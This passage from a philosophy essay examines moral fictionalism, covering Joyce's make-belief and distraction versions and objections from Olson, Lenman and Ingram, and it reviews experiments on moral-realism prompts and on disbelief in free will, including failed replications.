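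Sincere believers also make excuses, such as that the owner will not miss the money or that everyone does it. But a believer has to find an excuse that fits the case, and she may see through it later. A fictionalist can excuse any act by reminding herself that morality is a fiction, which she already believes. Joyce's claim that moral thinking protects people against rationalisation is therefore much harder to defend for make-belief than for belief.

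In a 2011 paper that Jaquet and Naar quote at length, Olson worries that make-believers will slip back into belief. He adds that the reminders needed to prevent this are the same thoughts the fictionalist must suppress if her precommitment is to strengthen her self-control. Jaquet and Naar reply that a committed error theorist will think about metaethics often enough to avoid slipping, but thinking about it that often makes the conflict worse, because it gives her more practice in calling the theory to mind.

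Jaquet and Naar reply that Frank's case is possible but shows only that moral make-belief can be weak, not that it is weak by nature, as the objection requires. Perhaps some people could develop a strong form of it with training. Olson fears that strengthening the attitude would turn it into belief. By Joyce's test this need not happen, because even a very strong attitude remains make-belief as long as the person would still deny its content in her most critical contexts.

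This reply defends the possibility of strong make-belief, but it is less helpful against Irwin. On Jaquet and Naar's own account, a person who reminds herself of error theory is already in a critical context. Frank stopped assenting to the claim that stealing is wrong, and his make-belief may not have been weak before then. Training that strengthens an attitude will not help someone who has just left the context in which he holds it.

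Mendonça and Ferreira (2010), in the Portuguese-language study *Ficcionalização da moral*, argue that the difficulty lies in deliberation itself. Joyce's solution, as they describe it, works as long as practical contexts stay separate from critical ones. But deciding what to do plausibly involves some critical reflection. If so, the fictionalist is back where she was before she adopted the fiction, needing to act on thoughts that her own reflection shows to be false. They also suspect that the feelings and motives that accompany moral judgement depend on people believing that its content is objective and binding.

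Their objection applies to some temptations more than others. A cashier who could pocket a note may never consider doing so. But Nora has a whole evening to think about an invitation, and most people in her position would ask themselves why they should keep their promise. The more an occasion calls for deliberation, the less Joyce can rely on the separation of contexts.

### Real reasons and pretend reasons

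In *Reasons for pretending and pretend reasons*, James Lenman (2023) attacks the idea that anyone could have a good reason to pretend in the first place. He imagines a house whose residents live by shared rules about privacy, chores, violence and friendship, which he calls the Dao. They value these rules because their life together depends on them. Some sceptical philosophers tell them that the rules rest on a false metaphysical presupposition, then advise them to carry on much as before while pretending that it is true.

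Lenman finds the advice baffling and poses a dilemma. The fictionalist thinks that some moral codes are worth pretending to believe and others are not. If this judgement is only a pretence, nobody has any reason to adopt the fiction. If it is really true, people already have real reasons to live by the code, and "there is no need to pretend". Error theory then looks mistaken as well, since morality would have the authority it was supposed to lack.

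Joyce accepts that the reasons are real, since they are hypothetical reasons, which his error theory never denied. But he can deny that this makes pretence unnecessary, because a person can have a real reason to do something and still need help to do it. Someone with an excellent reason to get up at six may still put the alarm clock on the other side of the room. In the invented example, Nora has a reason to keep her promise throughout, since the neighbour's help is worth 100 to her, but on Saturday the beach tempts her more. The make-belief is meant to get her to act on the reason she already has, and Lenman's dilemma does not show that she can do without it.

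But Lenman's wider argument suggests that Nora might get this help without pretending. He compares a plan in which people adopt the moral code that does the most good with one in which they also pretend that the code's authority comes from special metaphysical facts. Lenman cannot see what the pretence adds, because if the code is important, its importance gives it all the authority it needs. Nora could resolve never to break a promise, tell her friends, and expect them to hold her to it. If the resolution and the prospect of embarrassment added 12 to the value of going on Saturday, she would go without any fiction.

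Joyce has to show that make-believe obligation adds something to resolutions, publicity and habit. Some protection against temptation is better than none, but people who don't make believe usually have other protection. In the sit-ups example, a person can hold himself to fifty a day with a firm resolution and no thought of categorical reasons. Joyce could argue that people raised on moral concepts respond to them more readily than to resolutions, and in 2011 he does call moral thinking a well-honed tool that suits human psychology. That is a reasonable guess about believers, but it is less clear that moral thinking keeps its advantage over a plain resolution when someone thinks the obligation is unreal.

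Lenman objects that nobody can work out which fiction would best serve a group's preferences without taking a moral position. Someone has to decide whether everyone's preferences count equally, and whether children, the unborn and outsiders count at all. Adding up preferences and maximising the total means adopting utilitarianism, a disputed moral theory.

The argument from temptation can avoid this objection if it concerns only one person, because it then weighs Nora's preferences on one day against her own on another. But Lenman remarks in a note that asking the question for individuals runs into free-rider problems, and Nora's example supports this. Suppose the neighbour will help her on Thursday whether or not she keeps her promise, because he will never find out why she stayed away. Then she already prefers the beach on the first Wednesday, since she will get his help anyway. She has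 no weakness of will to guard against and no reason to bind herself. Joyce's argument supports the rules that protect people from their own short-sightedness, but that does not show that it supports other moral rules.

Lenman also draws a general lesson from Mackie, who argued that morality was an error and then spent the second half of his book working out moral rules. Following Simon Blackburn, Lenman calls this second activity "schmoralizing". People who had abandoned morality would still want rules against violence and theft, and they would meet to discuss them and come to care deeply about them. If the result looks exactly like morality, he says, the diagnosis of error begins to look premature. Joyce can answer, as he would answer Wright's similar objection, that a practice without categorical reasons is not morality. This will not persuade Lenman, who thinks that a person can condemn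 a murderer without attributing any such reason to him.

### From story to metaphor

Conservationists argue that any moral fictionalist must explain how people can give up moral belief and assertion and still be motivated as moral thought motivates them, and why they should replace moral belief at all. The more closely make-belief resembles belief in its effects, the easier it is to explain how it motivates people, but the harder it is to say what they gain by replacing belief with it.

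Joyce answers the question about the point of the change by arguing that a useful false belief needs other false beliefs to support it. He also quotes the philosopher Charles Peirce's warning that abandoning the search for truth leads to "a rapid deterioration of intellectual vigor". Olson doubts both claims. He thinks people can be strict about truth in mathematics and lax about it on a subject such as free will. He adds that Joyce himself accepts that no moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises, so error theory, which is not a moral claim, should not contradict anyone's moral beliefs.

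Jaquet and Naar accept Olson's point about mathematics but resist his other one. Error theory implies that "lying is wrong" is not true, and hence that it is not the case that lying is wrong. This contradicts the belief that lying is wrong, but does not support any claim that an act has a moral property. Joyce could therefore hold that positive moral claims never follow from non-moral ones, without saying the same of negative ones, and the conservationist's beliefs would still be in tension. So the fictionalist does gain consistency, but someone who cares mainly about resisting temptation might reasonably prefer to keep the contradiction rather than lose motivating force.

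Joyce's earlier, narrationist version of fictionalism models moral talk on storytelling, in which a speaker goes along with what she says without believing it. When Nora tells herself that she must go, the false claim itself has to move her, much as the witch frightens an audience.

A more recent, metaphorist version models moral talk on metaphor. A clerk who says that her manager is a dragon is telling her colleagues that the manager is fierce and best avoided. She believes that, but she does not believe that the manager is a dragon or expect her colleagues to believe it. Joyce anticipated this idea at the end of his 2011 article, where he imagined a community of error theorists who all understand "punching babies is morally wrong" as convenient shorthand for something non-moral. He compared their convention to those for metaphor, sarcasm and euphemism.

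Metaphor has an advantage under reflection. People can keep calling the manager a dragon after remembering that he is human, because the remark never depended on his being anything else. If "I must keep my word" worked the same way, Nora could recall error theory on Friday evening and go on using the sentence. Irwin's objection would not affect her, since she would have nothing to be disillusioned about.

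The metaphorist version makes the attitude easier to keep, but conservationists judge, with good reason, that it preserves the motivating force of moral thought no better than the narrationist one. What moves the clerk to avoid her manager is her belief that he is fierce. If Nora's moral sentence stands for her belief that keeping promises serves her, or for her dislike of letting people down, then those are what will move her on Saturday, and they were already weaker than her desire to go to the beach. The metaphor may make them more vivid, and this could sometimes be enough, as a smoker may find it easier to refuse a cigarette by thinking of it as a coffin nail. But if the idea of an inescapable requirement is to add force of its own, Nora has to be moved by something she thinks false, which is the original problem.

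The same conservationists criticise even later attempts to meet the two challenges, and conclude that error theorists do better to keep their moral beliefs. They accept that serious problems with conservationism would overturn this conclusion, but think there are none. This is disputable, because the conservationist is also vulnerable on Friday evening. She too can recall error theory, and if she believes in her obligation only while the theory is out of mind, she may lose her belief on remembering it as easily as the fictionalist loses her make-belief. She does gain a stronger attitude for as long as she holds it.

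### Tears in the cinema

Joyce replied in 2011 to the question of how mere pretence could affect what people do by saying that "humans are strange creatures". They weep over fictional characters. Their moral judgements change with the smell of a room or with whether they have just washed their hands, and a catchy tune can persuade them to spend money. An error theorist can exploit these oddities by letting herself feel guilt, anger and disgust as a moral believer would.

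A man who weeps in the cinema when a character dies alone in hospital may feel real grief, but he doesn't call the hospital or try to contact the family. If the emotions that fiction arouses typically don't lead to action, it doesn't help Joyce much that they are real, because he needs Nora to get up on Saturday and carry boxes.

The fictionalist can point out that the man does nothing because there is nothing he can do. He has no patient to visit, whereas Nora has a neighbour with a van outside. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't cover every case. Someone terrified by a monster on the screen could easily walk out of the cinema, but he usually stays in his seat because he knows the monster is unreal.

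Fictions sometimes change how people act in real life. A film about a famine may lead someone to give money, but she also believes that real people are starving. The drinker whose exaggerated thought keeps him sober also believes that drink may kill him. In such cases the fiction draws attention to something the person believes, and it is hard to tell how much the fiction by itself affects what they do.

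In Nora's case, the neighbour is real, and so is his disappointment if she stays away. Only the wrongness of disappointing him is fictional. If she pictures him waiting by the van and feels ashamed, her feeling has a real object, and it could well get her out of bed. But an abolitionist can picture the neighbour too. The make-believe obligation therefore has to motivate Nora beyond what her sympathy already does, and the example of the weeping filmgoer gives us no reason to expect that it will.

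Joyce's evidence about smells and tunes has a similar limit. It shows that people's judgements and purchases can change for reasons they would not endorse, but not that a thought someone considers false can defeat a strong desire. Advertising mostly urges people towards pleasures that are already close, and Nora is already inclined that way.

People usually drop a pretence when the stakes rise, as Mary Lincoln did. But in his introduction to a 2023 collection on moral and religious fictionalism, Joyce argues that a fictionalist can adopt some features of fiction without the others, and that critics must show why this feature has to be included. It is not obvious that it has to be, because Nora's case may differ from the theatre in a way that favours Joyce. An actor who hears someone shout "Fire!" abandons his part because he has learned something urgent about what to do. Nora learns nothing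 like that from error theory, and she could remember it on Friday evening without concluding that she ought to go to the beach. The threat to her make-believe comes from the theory combined with a desire that benefits from it.

### What remains when the fiction fails

Joyce also stresses how much non-moral motivation remains if the fiction fails. David, the error theorist in Joyce's 2011 article, still detests punching babies and, on non-moral grounds, wants severe treatment for anyone who does it. Joyce adds that, if things go as planned, the moral fiction never prompts an error theorist to do anything he would not choose on reflection for non-moral reasons. So a fictionalist whose make-belief fails still has affection, prudence and her dislike of being unreliable to motivate her.

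Irwin concedes some of this in his remark about the pen, where he allows that prudence may stop the thief. Ordinary motives are a reply to the fear that a fictionalist will do whatever she likes when tempted, but they do not support the third premise of Joyce's argument. In the invented example, they are already included in the 40 that Nora attaches to keeping her promise on Saturday, and they were not enough. If they were stronger, with her fondness for the neighbour adding another 12, she would go to help him without needing the fiction. The make-belief is useful only when ordinary motives would favour the act in advance but fail at the moment of temptation.

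An abolitionist can therefore accept everything Joyce says about David and draw the opposite conclusion. In *Moral Fictionalism vs Moral Abolitionism*, Herbert (2024) holds that it makes no sense to keep talking about objective morality after one stops believing in it. David's revulsion favours abolitionism, since it shows an error theorist behaving decently without make-belief. Joyce would have to reply that some temptations provoke no revulsion, and that many people who need no help to refrain from punching babies do need it to keep a tedious promise.

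Joyce's best reply for those cases appeals to habit. In *The Myth of Morality* he describes someone who grows up thinking of actions as right and wrong and later becomes an error theorist. By then this way of thinking is so ingrained that she continues it in daily life, and is happy to do so. The thought that she must keep her word occurs to her without deliberate effort, as it did when she believed it, and it may settle the matter before she has considered any alternative.

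This fits the way habits often outlast the beliefs that produced them. Someone who loses her faith may still feel uneasy about working on a Sunday. This also explains how the sit-ups rule could work for someone who knows the number is arbitrary, since after a few months he may stop thinking about the number. We would need experiments to find out whether people who come to doubt morality go on behaving as they did.

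Habit gives the third premise its most credible support, but it has two weaknesses. A habit formed by years of sincere belief may owe its strength to that belief, in which case it could fade in an error theorist over the decades, or never form in a child whose parents raised her on the fiction. Habit is also most reliable when a person does not stop to think. Nora's upbringing is enough if she turns the beach invitation down at once, but if she says that she will think about it, she has all evening to remember what she decided about obligations. To be safe, she needs a way to keep error theory out of her mind on such evenings. Joyce's 2024 book offers one, modelled on a stamp collector who becomes so absorbed that she forgets she is collecting only in order to be happy.

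## Joyce's later proposal: distracting oneself from disbelief

Nora could keep error theory out of her mind on Friday evening by thinking about something else. Joyce based a new version of fictionalism on this idea, first in his chapter of the 2023 collection and then in the 2024 book, where he calls it distraction fictionalism. The error theorist still disbelieves every moral claim, but in daily life she attends to the claims themselves rather than to her reasons for rejecting them, so her disbelief rarely affects what she does.

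### The paradox of happiness

Joyce models his proposal on an observation about happiness by the nineteenth-century utilitarian John Stuart Mill. People who aim directly at being happy, and keep checking whether they are, tend to be less happy than people who are absorbed in something else. Joyce also quotes another utilitarian of the period, Henry Sidgwick, who said of such goals that "in order to get them, one must forget them".

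Stephen Ingram sets out Joyce's main example in *What Should Fictionalists Say About…?*, a 2025 article in the *International Journal for the Study of Skepticism*. Janet wants above all to be happy. If she judged every activity by whether it was making her happier, she would probably enjoy none of them much, so she takes up stamp collecting and treats it as worth doing for its own sake. While she works on her collection, she stops thinking about whether she is happy and enjoys herself. On reflection, she would admit that collecting stamps has no such value and that what she really wants is happiness. Joyce does not think she is deceiving herself, at least not in a way that should worry her, because she knows her real aim and is just attending to something else.

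Joyce also compares the error theorist to a filmgoer who never stops believing that he is in a large room full of strangers, but is paying attention to the film. The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge called this state the suspension of disbelief. But a film lasts two hours, while a moral fiction has to last for years and cover most of what a person does. Janet's hobby is meant to show that someone can suspend disbelief for much longer.

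### The same advice for error theorists

Joyce thinks that error theorists are in Janet's position. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. There are Humean values, which depend on what people want.
2. There are no Kantian values, which would hold whatever people wanted.
3. People who deliberate explicitly about their Humean values tend to defeat them.
4. People who deliberate as if there were Kantian values do better, by the standard of their own Humean values.
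5. So in daily life an error theorist should forget the Humean truth and let Kantian values guide her thoughts, words and actions.

If Nora follows this advice, she will think on Saturday morning that she has to go because she promised, and won't think about what she gains by going. By Joyce's usual test she does not believe this, since she would still deny it if asked in earnest. Joyce calls her attitude nondoxastic acceptance, meaning acceptance without belief, and Lenman notes that Joyce now prefers this term to "make-belief". The new term suits the new proposal, since Joyce describes nondoxastic acceptance in his introduction to the 2023 collection as a general category that need not involve make-belief. In the book, he uses "pretence" for Janet only as a concession to his critics.

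The third step is a stronger claim than Joyce's earlier argument from temptation needed, which was only that people sometimes give in to a pleasure close at hand. Joyce now suggests that thinking directly about one's own goals is generally a poor way to reach them. Happiness fits this claim best, since checking whether one is enjoying a party interrupts the enjoyment. Friendship fits it fairly well too, because people notice when someone visits them only to feel less lonely.

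But many ordinary goals don't become harder to achieve when we think about them. Suppose Nora wants the neighbour's help with a job of her own next Thursday. Thinking about that job on Friday evening doesn't make it harder to get his help, and it may encourage her to get up and carry his boxes. If she goes to the beach instead, it is because Thursday is too far away to motivate her enough, not because she has thought about it too much. For goals like this, Joyce still has to rely on the argument from temptation.

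Even where the paradox applies, it may not favour moral thinking in particular. It gives Janet a reason to take an interest in something other than her own happiness, and an abolitionist can advise Nora to do the same. She could forget her own interests by thinking about the neighbour, who has a van to fill and a bad back. Joyce has to show that Nora would do even better by thinking that she is obliged to help him.

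Janet's case could also end without any fiction. After ten years of collecting, she may simply want a complete set of some rare issue for its own sake. Stamps would then be one of her ultimate aims, though it would still be false that they have value in themselves. Similarly, Nora might come to care about keeping her word for its own sake. This would be a new desire, and error theory gives her no reason to disown it. Joyce can answer that desires are too changeable to replace a moral rule, and that Nora needs the rule on exactly the days when she cares least about her word. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the comparison with Janet less useful, because nothing in Janet's story requires her to collect stamps when she doesn't feel like it.

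### Three benefits of a categorical fiction

Morris identifies three benefits that Joyce claims for the fiction, all of which depend on people following its rules regardless of what they want at the time.

The first benefit is that moral thoughts end deliberation. This helps with more than resisting temptation, because someone who reconsiders every commitment whenever a better offer arrives may become unable to decide at all.

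The second is that people who think and speak morally signal their allegiance to the values of their society. If Nora turns down a day at the beach by telling her friends that she promised to help a neighbour, they learn something about how she would treat a promise to them. If she said instead that the neighbour's help next Thursday was worth more to her than the beach, they would learn that she breaks promises when she expects to gain more by doing so.

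The third benefit is protection against weakness of will, which Joyce had already claimed in 2001.

Morris argues that Joyce's case rests largely on the third benefit. Whether it is good to stop deliberating, or to go along with prevailing rules, depends on whether the rules are good, and he thinks Joyce mostly assumes that they are. This seems right about signalling but a little too quick about deliberation. A mediocre rule can still help someone who would otherwise dither all week, just as any fixed bedtime helps a person who keeps putting off sleep. The difficulty for Joyce is that a fixed bedtime needs no moral backing, and a person might settle many other questions without it too.

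Some of the benefits also depend more on distraction than others. Nora could remember on Friday evening that there are no obligations and still tell her friends that she can't come because she promised. They would draw the same conclusion about her as before, and she would then be embarrassed to turn up at the beach. Her signal therefore does not depend on her staying absorbed in the fiction, though it might lose its value if her friends knew that she was a fictionalist, and Ingram raises a separate question about honesty here. The other two benefits are much more likely to disappear once she remembers error theory.

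### An attitude that feels like belief

Joyce writes that an error theorist who follows his advice well won't be particularly aware that her everyday attitude to morality is not sincere belief. She won't even be aware that she is following advice. He says the attitude will have "the phenomenology of belief", so it will feel like believing, and that it will have all the emotional, motivational and practical advantages of belief.

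This is more than Joyce's argument needs, since he says in the 2023 introduction that even 5 per cent of the benefits of belief might make fictionalism the best advice. But the stronger claim helps him with a dilemma that Jessica Isserow poses in the same collection. As Joyce summarises it, either moral make-believe is mentally exhausting to keep up, in which case it does harm of its own, or the features that distinguish it from belief prevent it from bringing the benefits of belief. Distraction offers a way to avoid both problems, because someone absorbed in a film makes no effort to believe in it and does not notice that she disbelieves it.

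However, an attitude can feel like belief without having the same effects, as with the terrified filmgoer who stays in his seat. The two also feel alike only while nothing disturbs the attitude, and much of a belief's strength shows when someone challenges it. Suppose a friend says to Nora, "He has three brothers to help him. What does it matter if you don't go?" A sincere believer might think in reply that it would be wrong to let him down. Nora can think this too, but if her friend presses her further, she reaches a claim that she would deny, even though she and the believer may have felt exactly the same until the friend spoke.

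Morris doubts that rules could feel like real moral commands to a fictionalist who knows they are open to review. Joyce would presumably say that the fictionalist is not aware of this in the relevant moments. He and Morris therefore seem to disagree about how far a person can keep something she knows out of her mind.

If Joyce is right about this, Nora's protection against temptation under distraction fictionalism depends on how often she remembers error theory. In the invented example of the beach, it depended on how much of the force of belief her make-believe kept. On the later account, the moral thought has the full force of belief while she is absorbed in it, and may have none once she remembers error theory. If she remembers on one tempting occasion in three, she is as well protected as a believer on the other two. That is considerably better than no protection, and about as good as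 a conservationist could expect if remembering error theory suspends the conservationist's belief in the same way.

Natalja Deng, another contributor to the 2023 collection, distinguishes thoroughgoing fictionalism, in which a person is so immersed that her acceptance differs from belief only in critical contexts, from a lightweight form, in which she may stay aware of the fiction and has more choice about which one to adopt. According to Joyce's introduction, Deng doubts that thoroughgoing acceptance can withstand critical scrutiny but is more hopeful about lightweight fictionalism in religion. Joyce's proposal is of the thoroughgoing kind. The lightweight kind would be easier to keep up, since a person who already knows that she is taking part in a fiction cannot be unsettled by discovering it. But it would be of little use to Nora, who wants a rule that she will not feel free to set aside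 on Friday evening.

### Whether Janet's pretence is flimsy

A familiar objection is that people can drop a fiction whenever it becomes inconvenient. Joyce replies that his critics misunderstand how the pretence works. He says Janet does not drop her pretence about stamps at the first opportunity, and there is no reason to expect her to, because she knows that it makes her happier and that keeping it up is in her interests. He adds that if the pretence did collapse, she would still have a reason to go on collecting, because collecting makes her happy, just as an error theorist keeps her practical reasons when her fiction fails.

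Joyce is right that a pretence need not be flimsy. But a good reason to stay in a state of mind does not always enable a person to stay in it. Someone with an important meeting in the morning has an excellent reason to fall asleep, and thinking about that reason is likely to keep her awake. Nora's reason for keeping up the fiction is similar. She can act on it in advance, when she is calm and choosing what habits to form. But on Friday evening she could consult it only by thinking about why she has the fiction, which she is supposed to be forgetting.

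Janet's pretence also survives partly because she rarely has to give up anything for it. Stamps hold her attention because she enjoys them, so acting in line with the fiction usually gives her immediate pleasure. Her case would be more like Nora's if she had planned to spend an evening cataloguing several hundred dull duplicates and her friends invited her out to dinner. She might well remember that she only collects stamps for fun, and go. This would be sensible, and it would do her hobby no harm. But a moral fiction that was as easy to set aside would fail in the cases for which Joyce recommends it.

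Joyce could answer that moral thoughts hold a person's attention in their own ways. Guilt is unpleasant but hard to ignore, so the fiction might hold Nora's attention even when what it requires is dull. This depends on whether guilt is still hard to ignore for someone who has concluded that she can't be guilty of anything, and the example of Janet gives no evidence about that.

### Hats and baldness

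Ingram is sympathetic to moral realism, the view that there are moral truths of the kind Joyce denies, but he says he means his questions as invitations to say more, not as objections. In *Replies to Critics*, Joyce (2025) answers him and the other contributors to the same issue's symposium on the book.

Ingram asks how closely a distraction is related to what a person is trying to forget. Stamps have little to do with happiness, so Janet can spend an afternoon on them without being reminded of her real aim. The error theorist, by contrast, tries to forget that nothing is right or wrong by thinking about what is right and wrong. Error theorists reject moral claims, so any moral thought she has might remind her of the theory. Ingram compares her to a balding man who collects hats to take his mind off his hair, even though hats are likely to remind him of it.

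If this is right, Nora's attitude is fragile even when nobody challenges her. Each moral thought protects her only while she is distracted from her disbelief, and it also threatens that distraction. The threat is greatest when she thinks hardest about what she owes her neighbour, and a fictionalist who has to avoid such thinking is poorly equipped for a difficult decision.

However, two subjects can be closely related without one regularly bringing the other to mind. A philosopher who thinks that there are no numbers presupposes what she denies whenever she does a sum, just as Nora does whenever she has a moral thought, but the philosopher can probably fill in a tax return without remembering her view. Moral thoughts are usually about particular people and what they need. When Nora thinks that she can't let the neighbour down, she is thinking about him, not about whether moral properties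 exist. Years of thinking this way without any philosophy may have given her a strong habit of not raising that question.

The philosopher has no motive to remember her theory while doing her accounts, because doubting that numbers exist won't reduce her tax bill. Nora, like Frank with the money, would welcome an excuse on Friday evening, so Ingram's point is most troubling when she is tempted. On ordinary occasions, such as when she is deciding whether to return a borrowed ladder she doesn't want, she could probably think moral thoughts all day and forget the theory.

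Ingram allows that Joyce can appeal to the practical reasons that remain when the fiction lapses. Judging by these comparisons, Joyce's better reply is that lapses may be infrequent and that an error theorist can return to her moral habits after each one, as a filmgoer can return to the film after checking his watch.

### Coping with an unwelcome theory

Ingram also asks what distraction would do for people who find error theory distressing. Someone who concludes that there are no moral facts may feel unable to think of herself as a good person. A political campaigner may decide that the justice she has worked for corresponds to nothing in reality. Apologising, forgiving and praising people may come to seem pointless, and the world may seem bleaker. People in this position could turn to distraction fictionalism for relief, as they might distract themselves from other troubles with television,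 music or work. Joyce does not recommend it for this purpose, but Ingram thinks any assessment of its benefits and drawbacks should include its effects on distressed people.

Psychologists have studied self-distraction as a way of coping with stress, and Ingram describes their evidence as mixed. The effects depend largely on the source of the stress and the kind of distraction. Doing a cryptic crossword during a painful medical procedure is very different from burying oneself in work to avoid thinking about a failing marriage. Psychologists often regard self-distraction as harmful in the long run because it brings relief without dealing with the cause of the stress. But it can help people through an intense period, especially if the distraction is positive, and give them time to find a better way of coping. Ingram cites research on survivors of the 2001 earthquakes in El Salvador as an example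 of distraction helping at first.

Ingram suspects that Joyce's kind of distraction would usually do harm when people use it in this way. It is a permanent way of thinking rather than a temporary relief, and it does not remove the cause of the distress. The distress is therefore likely to return whenever the person reflects on morality and remembers what she believes. He presents this as speculation about an empirical matter.

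Not all the evidence he cites supports this. A 2020 study by Waugh, Shing and Furr found that positive distraction, unlike avoidance, can help people cope with chronic stress as well as crises. Joyce's advice resembles both in part. Nora thinks about her neighbour, her friends and her promises, which are worthwhile things to think about, but she is also turning away from a conclusion she would rather not face. For someone distressed by error theory, following this advice might easily become avoidance.

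Ingram compares distraction with two strategies that he thinks help people more consistently. One is acceptance, or acknowledging a difficult thought and letting it come and go without fighting it. The other is positive reappraisal, or looking for what might be good in a stressful situation. He thinks both suit abolitionism better than fictionalism. An abolitionist can acknowledge that there are no moral truths and gradually adapt her idea of herself to that. She can also look for advantages, for example by trying to settle a quarrel without either side insisting that it is morally in the right. He says it is another empirical question whether people who do this cope better than distracted fictionalists.

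Acceptance is not strictly incompatible with fictionalism. Nora might make her peace with error theory in the seminar and still think in moral terms on Saturday. But acceptance involves letting the unwelcome thought occur, whereas distraction works best when it doesn't, so she could not do both on Friday evening. A fictionalist who coped by acceptance would have less distress but also less protection from temptation.

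Ingram notes that Joyce can answer part of this. Many people are not distressed by error theory, and Joyce accepts that fictionalism is better advice for some people than for others, so distressed error theorists may be among those who should do something else. Distressed error theorists would also find distraction hardest, since upsetting thoughts tend to come back. David, the error theorist in Joyce's 2011 article, is untroubled by his theory and has no need to dwell on it, so someone like him would probably find it much easier to forget.

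## Experiments on whether doubt and pretence change behaviour

Joyce claims that make-belief would help people resist temptation, and experiments could test whether it does. No known study has followed convinced error theorists over time. But psychologists have asked people leading questions about whether morality is objective, given them texts arguing against free will, and studied pills and games that seem to help people who know the pills are placebos and the games are pretend.

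### Prompts about whether morality is real

The most relevant experiments are in Young and Durwin's *Moral realism as moral motivation* (2012). Durwin stood near subway stations in Boston collecting for a charity that helps poor children, and 138 passers-by stopped to talk to him. He asked 46 of them whether they agreed that some things are "just morally right or wrong" wherever a person comes from, and another 45 whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that moral questions have no absolutely right answers. He asked the other 47 neither question. People asked the realist question were twice as likely to donate as people in the other two groups, who donated at about the same rate as each other.

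In an online version, 200 people said how much of $20 they would give to a charity of their choice. They offered $9.86 on average after the realist question, $7.32 after a milder antirealist one and $6.17 after a question about online studies. The last two figures do not differ significantly.

These results fit Joyce's view that people are more strongly motivated by a requirement when they think it holds regardless of what they want. They give less support to the fear that doubt makes people behave worse, since the antirealist groups gave no less than people who had not thought about the question. An abolitionist could find this reassuring.

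The evidence has some weaknesses. In the street experiment, Durwin knew the hypothesis and assigned people to groups in sequence, not at random, although Young and Durwin report the same basic pattern with canvassers who didn't know what they were testing. The realist question also had different effects in the two experiments. On the street, it doubled the share of people who gave. Online, 80 per cent of the realist group offered something, against 90 per cent of each of the other groups, but more of the realist group offered the full $20.

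Nearly everyone said yes to whichever question they heard. Only one person on the street disagreed, and 195 of the 200 people online said yes. Since the realist and antirealist questions suggest opposite views, many people would probably have said yes to either. The question seems to have drawn their attention to one of several views they already found plausible, without giving them a new conviction.

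This makes the experiments a weak test of belief but a fairly good model of distraction fictionalism, which depends on the thoughts a person attends to. A passer-by who has just agreed that some things are simply wrong may give more, even if he would have agreed with the opposite a minute later. But Young and Durwin expect that the effect would probably disappear if people had both views in mind. Nora would have both in mind if she remembered error theory on Friday evening while thinking about her promise. Unlike the passers-by, she has also rejected the realist view.

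In 2013 Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak reported that doubt can make people behave worse. Participants read an argument for either moral relativism, the view that right and wrong vary between cultures, or moral absolutism. Those who read the relativist argument were more likely to cheat in a raffle. In another experiment, people who read a relativist description of morality were more willing to commit petty theft than those who read an absolutist one.

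Relativism differs from error theory because a relativist can still say that stealing is wrong in a society whose code forbids it. Relativism may even provide a better excuse, since a relativist can tell himself that cheating in the raffle is permissible by his own standards, whereas error theory implies that there are no moral permissions.

A surprising effect of a few words on moral behaviour needs large replications before anyone relies on it. A well-known experiment found that people who tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a later task than people who recalled books they had read at school. Twenty-five later replications, with 5,786 participants in all, followed a single protocol fixed in advance. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*, the reminder had no observable effect.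 This does not refute Young and Durwin, who asked a different question and measured generosity.

### Disbelief in free will

Researchers have studied disbelief in free will far more than disbelief in morality. The two are related because people who stop believing that anyone chooses freely may also stop believing that anyone deserves blame. Vohs and Schooler (2008), in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, reported that people cheat more when they stop believing in free will.

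In their first experiment, 30 people read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick. Half read one that rejected free will, and the others read one about consciousness that did not mention free will. Everyone then did 20 sums for money. The experimenters told them that a fault in the program would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to solve the sums honestly. Those who had read the passage against free will let the answers appear more often than the others did.

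Their other experiment, with about 120 people, tested a more active form of cheating. Participants read 15 statements, one a minute, and then answered hard test questions for a dollar per correct answer. Some of them could overpay themselves without being caught. Those who had read statements against free will and had a chance to cheat took the most money.

These were very large effects for such small groups, and later researchers could not reproduce them. Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020), in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, ran five studies with similar materials. Their participants worked on paper, saw the correct answers and reported their own scores, and the best ten scores won a $10 bonus. Buttrick and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, repeated the Crick experiment with 621 people. An earlier attempt had failed, and they found that neither a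 clearer text nor a more reliable questionnaire made a difference.

The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. Nadelhoffer and colleagues calculated the figures for the 2008 experiments.

| Experiment | People | Fall in belief in free will | Rise in cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vohs and Schooler, Crick passage | 30 | 1.20 | 0.88 |
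| Vohs and Schooler, 15 statements | about 120 | 1.46 | 0.84 |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, Crick passage | 283 | none detected | none detected |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, Crick passage, cheating measured before belief | 268 | none detected | none detected |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, 15 statements | 982 | 0.15 | none detected |
| Buttrick and colleagues, Crick passage | 621 | none detected | none detected |

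The experiment with 982 people is the most informative of these, because the statements did lower belief in free will a little. If anything, the people who had read them claimed slightly fewer correct answers, averaging 9.88 out of 15, compared with 10.11 for the others.

FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts and records all of them as failures. Two of them come from the Many Labs 5 project, so they are not independent of each other.

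In *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Texts, statements and videos against free will lowered belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations on average. They also appeared to increase antisocial behaviour by 0.33 standard deviations. But most of this effect came from small studies, while large ones tended to show no effect, a pattern that often appears when researchers publish mainly positive results. After correcting for this, the team found no effect on antisocial behaviour, even when they analysed only experiments that had clearly changed people's beliefs.

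Only eight experiments tested whether changing belief in free will affects cheating. The average effect was 0.69 in the published experiments and 0.23 in the unpublished ones, and the combined effect was not significant. Another analysis, of how the significant results were distributed, gave no clear evidence for or against an effect on behaviour.

These null results could reassure error theorists. If people behave as before when they start to doubt free will, perhaps they would do the same when they start to doubt morality. But that would also weaken the case for fictionalism, since people who lose nothing by giving up moral belief do not need a substitute for it.

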